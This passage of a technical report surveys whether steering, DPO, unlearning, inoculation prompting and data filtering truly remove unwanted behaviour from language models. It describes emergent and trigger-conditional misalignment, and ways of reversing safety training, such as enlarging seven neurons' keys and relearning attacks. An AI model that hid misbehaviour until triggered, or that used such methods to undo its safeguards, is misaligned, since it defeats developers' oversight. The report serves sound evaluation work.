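Deleting something a model uses may have little effect if other parts of the model make up for it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They disabled one layer's attention by replacing its output with the output it had produced for an unrelated prompt. They measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's original answer before and after this replacement.

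In McGrath and colleagues' examples, disabling an attention layer made a later one contribute more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. When the researchers disabled layers in the middle of the model, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer normally adds 10 points to the score for "baseball", disabling it would lower that score by only about 3 points. A developer who looked only at the final answer would badly underestimate the layer's normal role.

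Other researchers had seen similar backup behaviour in the small model GPT-2. They suspected it came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't learn to depend on any one of them. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may sometimes break parts of a network by accident, which would favour redundancy, but they call this conjecture.

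Their experiment disabled whole layers and tested recall of facts, so the 70% figure does not apply to deleting one direction for insults. It also does not show whether later layers rebuilt the missing information or only its effect on the answer. Elazar and colleagues found that deleted information can come back. In the version of their experiment where BERT could see the target word, they deleted part-of-speech information (12 classes) at one of the first seven layers, then trained new probes on the layers after it. These probes were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. After deletions in the later layers, accuracy fell by 17 to 46 points.

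A weak effect from deleting a concept is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use it, unless the edit comes too late for any layer to compensate. The phrase-boundary result meets that condition because Elazar and colleagues edited BERT's final activations.

### Pruned concepts after retraining

A concept can also return if training continues. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested this in three small models that were already several years old. They trained the models to label names of people, places and organisations in news text, ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names, and pruned the top half by setting their weights to zero. They then retrained the models on the same task.

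In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, pruning lowered the score on all names from 0.937 to 0.034, where 1 is perfect. Retraining for two passes through the training data raised it to 0.915. The neurons that responded most strongly to place names had been concentrated in the last layer, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. One neuron that had responded most to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" now also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

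Pruning half the neurons did not stop the models from relearning the concept, but this doesn't show that a trace of the concept survived. The retraining data taught the models place names directly, and two passes of retraining is a lot when the original training took only three. Lo and colleagues did not compare the pruned models with one that had never learned the task. Part of the move to earlier layers may also be an artefact of ranking neurons against one another, because removing the top-ranked neurons necessarily puts others at the top.

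The random control also casts doubt on whether the place-name neurons were the main ones behind the task. In DistilGPT2, pruning them lowered the score from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. If the place-name neurons had been the main ones, pruning them should have done more harm than pruning random ones.

### Edits that work through an unused pathway

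Even an edit that stops a behaviour may leave the model's own mechanism in place. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that copies its input x. It computes three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third number carries x to the output. The first also equals x but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

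Now suppose a developer deletes the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves the third number alone. The activation's component along v is x/√2, so directional ablation gives

h′ = (x/2, −x/2, x)

and the output is 2 × (−x/2) + x = 0. The network no longer copies its input, so the edit looks like a success. But the third number still carries x to the output as before, and the edit has only made the dormant number cancel it. If further training reduced the weight on the second number from 2 to 1, the output would become x/2, and part of the behaviour would be back.

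Makelov and colleagues studied copying an activation's component along a direction from one run of a model into another, rather than deleting it. If we run the tiny network on x = 1 and copy in the component along v from a run on x = 5, the hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1). The output is then 5, as it would be for x = 5, even though the third hidden number, which normally carries the input, is still 1.

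They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences. In one, Mary and John go to a shop, and John hands some milk to someone whose name the model must supply. The right answer is "Mary", and the model finds it partly by tracking which name came first. They trained two directions, one in an MLP block and one in the residual stream. Each was trained so that copying the model's activations along it from a sentence with the names in the other order would make the model answer "John". In the table, a fall of 100% means the model no longer favours the right name, and a larger fall means it favours the wrong one.

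| What they copied | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but copying only one direction within it cut that preference by almost half. Removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output on its own eliminated most of this reduction. The researchers concluded that the trained direction had activated a dormant pathway.

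Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the method for training such directions, disputed this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that the tiny network's third number, which does carry the signal, also counts as an illusion under the test. Copying that number from the run with x = 5 into the run with x = 1 gives an output of 5, but copying along the direction left after removing the part that can't affect the output gives only 1.8.

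Wu and colleagues also objected that changing 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, since GPT-2 gets over 90% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of the model share the signal, so a part that halves the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, which Wu and colleagues reasonably called overfitting. If someone did find a convincing case, Wu and colleagues would treat it as a discovery about the network's hidden structure instead of an illusion.

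For someone who wants to remove a behaviour, the label matters less than whether the model's usual way of producing the behaviour still works. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a way to measure this. Copying the whole activation at some point in the model requires no training and transfers whatever the model itself computes there. If a trained direction has a much larger effect than the whole activation that contains it, the model's normal computation does not explain the difference.

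In one example, a small Qwen model judged a film review. At one word and layer, copying the whole activation moved the answer 9% as far as switching the entire review did, while copying along a trained direction moved it 86% as far. Across six small models, copying along trained directions had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, copying the whole activation did not significantly move the answer the intended way but copying along the trained direction did, although most of these effects were small. Most of the trained directions' extra effect disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the whole activation's effect instead of to change the answer as much as possible.

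This evidence is much broader than that in the two earlier papers, and it indicates that the size of a trained edit's effect is a poor guide to how the model works. But Tanyel and Ayvaz tested copying in base models, not deletion or steering in chat models. They suggest that an edit trained to remove a harmful behaviour could suppress it through a route the model doesn't normally use, leaving the usual route in place, but they leave testing this to future work. The risk should be smaller for a difference of means, because it isn't trained to produce a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, under certain assumptions and to a first approximation, copying along such a direction has the same effect as copying the whole activation.

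### When one direction is enough

Some behaviours depend largely on one direction. In GPT-2's name task, copying activations along a single direction of the residual stream changed 74.8% of the answers. After further tests of how later attention heads respond to this direction, Makelov and colleagues judged it faithful to the model's own computation. Wu and colleagues trained their own direction at the same layer and changed about 70% of answers. But copying along the single direction had a larger effect than copying the whole residual stream, so training may have exaggerated the direction's importance.

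Refusal is the best-known case in chat models. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite earlier work which found that a single direction, computed as a difference of means, governs refusal in the models tested. Editing this direction out of the weights reduced refusals. Che and Li found that moving a refusal direction within its normal range had a detectable effect, which supports the earlier result. Karvonen and Marks's edits to race and gender directions also closed most of the gaps in hiring decisions.

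In each of these cases the model has roughly two options (one name or the other, refuse or comply, interview or reject), which may be why erasing a single direction has such a large effect. Insults are probably harder to remove this way, since a chatbot can insult someone with a slur, a threat or a polite sneer, and these may not all depend on the same direction.

### Testing a claim of removal

Before claiming to have removed the insults, the chatbot's developers should run at least five tests:

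1. Let the edited model write complete replies and check those, not its choice between lettered answers. If 3,000 independent replies contain no insults, the true rate on that kind of message is probably below 1 in 1,000.
2. Use messages that played no part in building the edit, including other languages, angry customers and deliberate attempts to provoke an insult. Report each group separately, because a good average can hide a group on which the edit fails.
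3. Compare the edit with random edits that delete as many directions at the same layers and change the activations by as much. The real edit should reduce insults far more, and the model should still be able to answer questions about refunds.
4. Train new probes after the edit, both linear and non-linear, at the edited layer and every later one. Test them on new conversations, and separately within complaints and ordinary enquiries. If the probes still find the concept, the developers can't claim to have erased it, even if the insults have stopped.
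5. Keep the edit in place and train the model a little further, once on ordinary customer-service data and once on a few insulting replies, alongside a similar model that never insulted anyone. If the edited chatbot starts insulting people much sooner, the edit only suppressed the behaviour.

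## Do prompting and fine-tuning remove behaviour more completely?

Prompting and fine-tuning usually don't remove behaviour more completely than representation engineering does. A prompt can only suppress a behaviour, and most fine-tuning leaves enough of it in the weights for modest further training to bring it back. Keeping unwanted material out of the original training data works much better, but it can't fix a model that has already been trained.

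### Prompting

An instruction to be polite doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't remove the model's ability to produce insults. It is also unlikely to achieve linear erasure, because the model has to encode what an insult is to avoid one.

Prompts can suppress a behaviour well, and did so better than steering in tests by Wu, Yu and colleagues. But they can fail even when nobody is trying to defeat them. Karvonen and Marks's anti-bias instructions failed once the prompt included ordinary details about the job.

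### What preference training changes inside a model

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it could in principle remove a behaviour. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined what DPO changed in GPT-2 Medium, a small, old model, when it made the model less toxic.

Each of the model's 24 MLP blocks contains 4,096 neurons. Neuron i has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, both lists of numbers. The block compares the activation x with every key and adds up the values according to how well the keys match:

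MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The function σ passes on strong positive matches and shrinks strong negative ones almost to zero. When a neuron's key matches, its value makes certain words more likely.

Lee and colleagues looked for the neurons that promote toxic words by training a linear probe on about 560,000 online comments, then picking the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Some promoted swear words, and others insults such as "idiots" and "losers". They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3.

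DPO barely changed the toxic neurons. Throughout the model, the weights before and after training had cosine similarities above 0.99. But many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the activation, so that it matched the toxic keys less well. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypassed the toxic neurons and left the model's ability to produce toxic text in place.

Suppose a toxic neuron has the key (1, −1) and receives the activation (2, 1), so the match is 2 − 1 = 1. After DPO, the activation is (1.6, 1.5) and the match is only 0.1. The neuron now adds about a tenth as much toxicity, but multiplying its key by 10 brings the match back to 1. Lee and colleagues undid the training by enlarging the keys of seven toxic neurons in this way, out of about 98,000 MLP neurons in the model. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, slightly above its value before DPO, and perplexity stayed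 at 23.3.

Steering did almost as well as DPO. Subtracting the probe's direction at the last layer lowered the original model's toxicity to 0.245, with a perplexity of 23.6.

### Most of the effect lies outside the toxic neurons

Later work corrected part of this explanation. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took four models before DPO and set the 256 most toxic neurons in each to their average activations after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2% in Gemma 2 2B, so quieting these neurons explains only part of DPO's effect.

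The rest came from small shifts spread across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of them contributed less to the toxicity direction and the others contributed more, with a net reduction. Many of the helpful changes came from neurons that push away from toxic language. Yang and colleagues then imitated this pattern by shifting the activations of many neurons at run time, without training the model. The table gives average toxicity scores:

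| Model | Original | Probe direction subtracted | DPO | Many neurons shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.310 | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.335 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 0.216 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.350 | 0.191 | 0.125 |

DPO beat simple steering in all four models, but the distributed edit matched or beat DPO. The edit's results on language quality were mixed. It gave lower perplexity than DPO, but its continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real text.

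The correction revises the account of where DPO acts but supports the idea of a bypass, because the neurons' values before and after training again had a cosine similarity of 0.99. Yang and colleagues did not try to reverse the training. Because its effect is spread so widely, changing seven neurons might not be enough to reverse it in the larger models. Fine-tuning may be enough, since Lee and colleagues cite earlier cases in which as few as 100 examples undid a model's safety training.

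Lee and colleagues suspect the changes are so small because DPO penalises a model for drifting far from its original behaviour. This penalty preserves the model's other abilities, but it may also preserve the unwanted one.

### Training that hides a behaviour

Training can also leave a behaviour intact in situations the developers don't test. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied this using emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also give dangerous medical advice.

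Researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then tried to correct it by training it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. With the most training, misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost disappeared. But when the prompt asked for an answer in a code-like format, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that format. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The additional training therefore removed most of the misalignment, but testing with only ordinary questions would have missed what was left.

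Mixing good and bad examples in one dataset hid much more of the misalignment. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, compared with 25.0% with the code-like format. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model behaved normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

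The company's chatbot could fail in the same way. If it learned from angry complaints to insult people, and its developers then retrain it on polite replies to refund requests, it may still insult people who complain.

### Unlearning by scrambling activations

Machine unlearning is a more direct attempt at removal. Most research on it concerns knowledge, such as facts that could help someone build a weapon. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains a model so that its activations on texts containing such knowledge move towards a random vector, while its activations on other texts stay the same.

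A method called ELM, which Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, introduced, gives the model a clearer target. It compares the next-token probabilities after two openings, one that presents the writer as an expert in the subject (c₋) and one that presents a novice (c₊). The model then learns to match

P_erased(x) ∝ P(x) × (P(x | c₊) / P(x | c₋))^η

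where η sets the strength. Suppose a technical term has a probability of 0.3 normally, 0.4 after the expert's opening and 0.1 after the novice's. With η = 1, its weight falls to 0.3 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.075 before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25%, RMU reduced the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr from 64.4% to 30.5%, and ELM reduced it to 29.7%. Accuracy on MMLU fell by no more than 2 points with either method. ELM's text on the erased subject was more fluent than RMU's. Linear probes trained on the edited models' activations did little better than chance at every layer.

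RMU comes close to linearly erasing the answers, but it does not remove the knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge from RMU models, although probes fail on them. A probe reads only activations, so it can't detect information that remains in the weights but no longer reaches the activations in a readable form.

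### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger propose a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should give no clue to which year is right. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

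Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use a practical test. They make a model unlearn a set of independent facts, retrain it on four-fifths of them and ask about the rest. Learning when one organisation was founded doesn't teach a model when another was, so if the model can again answer questions about the remaining fifth, that knowledge must still have been in its weights.

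Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One of the other two trains the model to make the facts less likely, and the second trains it on wrong answers. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, its original training on large amounts of text, accuracy on the held-back questions after retraining was always at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. This overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing also earns marks. If the original model scored 80% and the unlearned model 70%, the ratio would be 88%, but only about 82% of the accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing would have returned. By either measure, most of the knowledge had survived. It also came back when Deeb and Roger made the unlearning strong enough to ruin the model's performance on other subjects.

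The result was different for invented birthdays added by fine-tuning. The ratio was below 35% for two of the methods, not far above chance, but it stayed high for RMU. Facts learned late in training may therefore be easier to remove. That would help a company whose chatbot learned to insult people during fine-tuning, but the evidence comes from one dataset of facts.

The test is also harder to apply to insults. Deeb and Roger exclude general abilities such as coding, because practising part of an ability teaches the rest. The same is true of insulting people, so a relearning test for the chatbot still needs a comparison model.

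More recent unlearning methods have not solved the problem. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduces K-FADE and compares it with RMU and ELM. A short training run restored nearly all the hazardous biology knowledge, whichever method had been used. K-FADE was the most resistant when the new training text was unrelated to biology, but not when it was related.

The knowledge can also return by accident. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks partly undid unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of this to syntax: training on harmless sentences can bring back forgotten ones with a similar structure, even when the topic differs. A company that controls its own model could repeat the unlearning after each update, which *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* recommends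 as a precaution that takes little compute. The company can't do this for copies of the model that other people have downloaded.

### Knowledge left in the token embeddings

Knowledge may return so easily partly because unlearning methods edit the wrong parts of a model. Most focus on the MLP blocks, but the embeddings that supply each token's starting activation also carry knowledge. For example, the embedding for "Hogwarts" is already similar to those for other words from the Harry Potter books.

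Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, introduced a method called EMBER that edits this table. It approximates the embedding eₜ of each token t as a sum of features that small groups of tokens share:

eₜ ≈ Σᵢ Yᵢₜ zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the direction of feature i, and Yᵢₜ is the amount of that feature in token t. EMBER picks out the features that occur mostly in words about the unwanted concept and has a language model check them. It then subtracts them from the embeddings of those words, leaving the rest of each embedding unchanged.

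The researchers erased 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and the Second World War, from two chat models. They fine-tuned each edited model on a few paragraphs about the erased concept and asked it multiple-choice questions. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 84% before editing. CRISP is an unlearning method based on sparse-autoencoder features, and SNMF deletes the concept's features from the MLP weights.

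| Method | After erasure | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 23% | 70% |
| RMU and EMBER | 22% | 47% |
| CRISP | 37% | 76% |
| CRISP and EMBER | 27% | 52% |
| SNMF and EMBER | 29% | 35% |

RMU scored almost the same with and without EMBER before relearning, but the scores differed by 23 points afterwards. Testing the edited model only before relearning would have missed this benefit. EMBER helped less in Gemma 2 2B, where it lowered accuracy after relearning from 56% to 47% for RMU and from 55% to 42% for CRISP.

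The relearning paragraphs may have taught the models some of the answers, so these figures don't show exactly how much old knowledge survived. The paragraphs were the same for every method, so the comparison between methods is still fair. Random changes of similar size to the same embeddings erased much less, which suggests that the direction of the edit matters.

EMBER changed at most 174 tokens in Llama. After SNMF and EMBER erased Harry Potter from Gemma, the model could still describe Prince Harry. But after the same combination erased Valentine's Day from Llama, the model got stuck in a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. EMBER edits only English tokens, so an erased concept may still be accessible in other languages.

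This suggests checking the chatbot's embeddings of abusive words as well as its layers. However, Suslik and colleagues erased knowledge about subjects, and an insult made of ordinary words would have no distinctive tokens to edit.

### Steering while the model trains

Developers can also try to stop a model from learning a behaviour, instead of removing it afterwards. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as "evil". Software can build one from a written description of the trait. It collects replies written under a prompt that encourages the trait and under one that discourages it, then computes the difference between the model's mean activations for the two sets.

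*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes two uses of these vectors. Developers can subtract the "evil" vector from a finished model at run time, which suppresses the trait but leaves it in the weights. In preventive steering, they instead add the vector during training and remove it afterwards.

Developers can keep training from making a model more evil by adding an "evil" direction to its activations during training. Suppose the training data would be easiest to imitate if the activations lay 3 units further along that direction. Ordinary training would change the weights until they produced those 3 units. If the developers add the 3 units themselves, training doesn't push the weights in that direction, and the finished model is no more evil than before. If they add 5, training may change the weights to subtract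 2, which moves the finished model slightly away from the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a similar explanation.

Kaczér and colleagues compared preventive steering with other defences on datasets of bad code and bad legal, medical and security advice. In supervised fine-tuning, steering was very good at stopping emergent misalignment and kept the replies coherent, but it made the model worse at learning the narrow task. In reinforcement learning, it could stop the model from learning the task at all, presumably because a model steered towards evil rarely produced a reply that earned a reward.

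Their best method mixed ordinary chat examples into the training data. They chose examples to which a deliberately misaligned model assigned much lower probability than an aligned one did, and left out refusals. This stopped most emergent misalignment without preventing the model from learning. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in benign data can leave misalignment that appears only when a trigger is present. They used unselected examples, so selecting them may avoid the problem, but only a test with triggers could show whether it does.

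Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, does the opposite of preventive steering by deleting the unwanted direction from the activations throughout training, so the model can't use it to lower its training error. Developers then run the finished model without the deletion. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, lists this technique among methods for stopping unwanted lessons from spreading beyond the training data. Concept ablation, like preventive steering, needs access to activations and a direction for the trait. It can protect only against concepts developers thought to delete, and the model may learn the same behaviour through another direction.

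### Inoculation prompting

Developers can get a similar effect with a prompt. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to misbehave to the training examples and leave it out when people use the model. The instruction accounts for the bad behaviour, so training pushes the model less towards misbehaving in general. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" substantially reduced emergent misalignment on several datasets.

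Some of the behaviour may have become tied to the instruction rather than removed. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples. When prompts used the same answer format as those questions, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. They repeated the training with an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character. Seven of ten models then gave that name at most 1% of the time, but restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to almost 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could trigger the behaviour. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and only very similar wording brought the behaviour back.

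According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in the reinforcement learning of its production models, and a 2025 report by MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it substantially reduced emergent misalignment. That training probably uses replies the model wrote itself, so Dubiński and colleagues tested a simpler version of such training with GPT-4.1. Training on the model's own replies reduced the misalignment but did not remove it. When they restored the inoculation prompt, 11.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's replies. Similar but harmless prompts no longer triggered any misalignment.

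Inoculating a model earlier in its training also reduces misalignment without removing it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies inoculation between pretraining and the final fine-tuning. After later training on risky advice, the misalignment rate on questions in that domain was 0.21, versus 0.49 without inoculation. An ordinary inoculation prompt did better on those questions and about equally well on others.

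### Training a vector into the weights

Developers can also train a steering vector's effect into the weights, as CASAL did for "I don't know" replies. Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, did the same for honesty in Llama 2 13B Chat. The training adjusted the weights to reduce

(1 − cos(h, v)) / 2

where v is the honesty vector and h is the activation at a chosen position. This term is 0 when the two point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. A second, smaller term rewarded the right answer and kept the text from breaking down.

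An AI judge compared the honesty of the models' replies to 20 morally ambiguous questions and 21 prompts that gave the model a reason to lie. It preferred the tuned model to the original on 65% and 71% of these, respectively. It preferred a model with ordinary fine-tuning on true and false statements to the original on only 30% and 33%, with many ties. Across all 41 prompts, the judge preferred the tuned model to the steered one on 51% and the steered one on 27%, but with so few prompts this difference could be chance.

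Ackerman did not test whether further training would undo the effect. The same procedure with the vector reversed made the model more dishonest, so training could easily bring out the model's ability to lie.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, use steering to help reinforcement learning find behaviour that a model rarely shows. For each question, they sample several answers at different steering strengths β and give each one the reward

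r = r₀ + αβ

where r₀ is the reward for a correct answer and α sets how much the behaviour counts. If α is 1, a correct answer at strength 0.3 earns 1.3, a correct unsteered answer earns 1, and a wrong answer at strength 0.3 earns only 0.3. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely without steering. This gave better control over traits such as verbosity and expressed confidence than simply rewarding the trait, with no loss of accuracy. But the method teaches a model to prefer one style. It has no step that deletes the ability to write in another.

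### Putting a concept where developers can cut it out

Removing a concept would be easier if developers knew in advance where the model would store it. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained small networks to compress colours into four or five numbers and then reconstruct the colours. During training, they pushed the networks to encode red in the first number, using labels for only about 0.09% of the examples.

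Deleting the weights attached to that number destroyed the network's ability to reproduce both red and cyan, which used the same number. Fraser and Wielopolski then trained other networks to use that number only for red. In the best of these, deletion raised the error for red from 0 to 0.34, about what a random colour would give, and left the other colours they measured intact.

This clearly demonstrates removal by design, but the networks were tiny and red is a much simpler concept than an insult. Fraser and Wielopolski also selected the best of 60 training runs and did not test how quickly a network could relearn red.

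*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) applies a related idea to language models by directing unwanted knowledge into chosen weights during training, so that developers can delete those weights later. It argues that this works better than data filtering when some labels are missing, because once a model has started to store a subject in the chosen weights, it tends to store what it learns from unlabelled examples of that subject there too.

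### Filtering the training data

Filtering hazardous knowledge out of the pretraining data can avoid the need to remove it later. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests this approach. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, on 300 million tokens, meant to teach them the knowledge. They withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after training. An attacker with enough good data could still succeed, but the paper estimates that collecting it might cost tens of thousands of dollars.

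*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training that suppresses the unwanted subject during pretraining. At every model size tested, this more than doubled measured resistance to relearning compared with filtering alone or RMU, and did limited harm to other abilities.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading laboratories include a basic form of pretraining data filtering in their safety work, and *Beyond Data Filtering* names OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the companies adopting it. Deciding what to filter is difficult because labelling a whole pretraining dataset accurately is expensive. Unwanted passages also appear in useful documents, so discarding whole documents loses good material. Filtering individual tokens can reduce this loss.

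Filtering pretraining data suits rare technical facts better than insults. A model could still assemble insults from ordinary words, and it needs to recognise them in customers' messages. The company would also have to pretrain a new model, which costs far more than fixing the old one.

The table compares the methods using the report's definitions of suppression, linear erasure and removal. None of the evidence on removal comes from a test on insults.

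| Method | Suppression | Linear erasure | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Often, while the prompt is present | Unlikely | No |
| Steering at run time | Often, while the edit is on | Only with edits designed for it, such as LEACE | No |
| Preference training (DPO) | Yes | No direct evidence | No: a small edit restored toxicity in GPT-2 |
| Unlearning (RMU, ELM) | Yes | Nearly, for answers to test questions | No: brief retraining restored most knowledge |
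| Unlearning with EMBER | Yes | No direct evidence | Partial: less knowledge returned |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes, on most ordinary prompts | No direct evidence | No: triggers brought the behaviour back |
| Preventive steering | Yes, with supervised fine-tuning | No direct evidence | Unknown |
| Concept anchoring | Yes, for colours | No direct evidence | Promising for colours, without a relearning test |
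| Filtering pretraining data | Yes, for specialised knowledge | No direct evidence | Closest: relearning took far more training |
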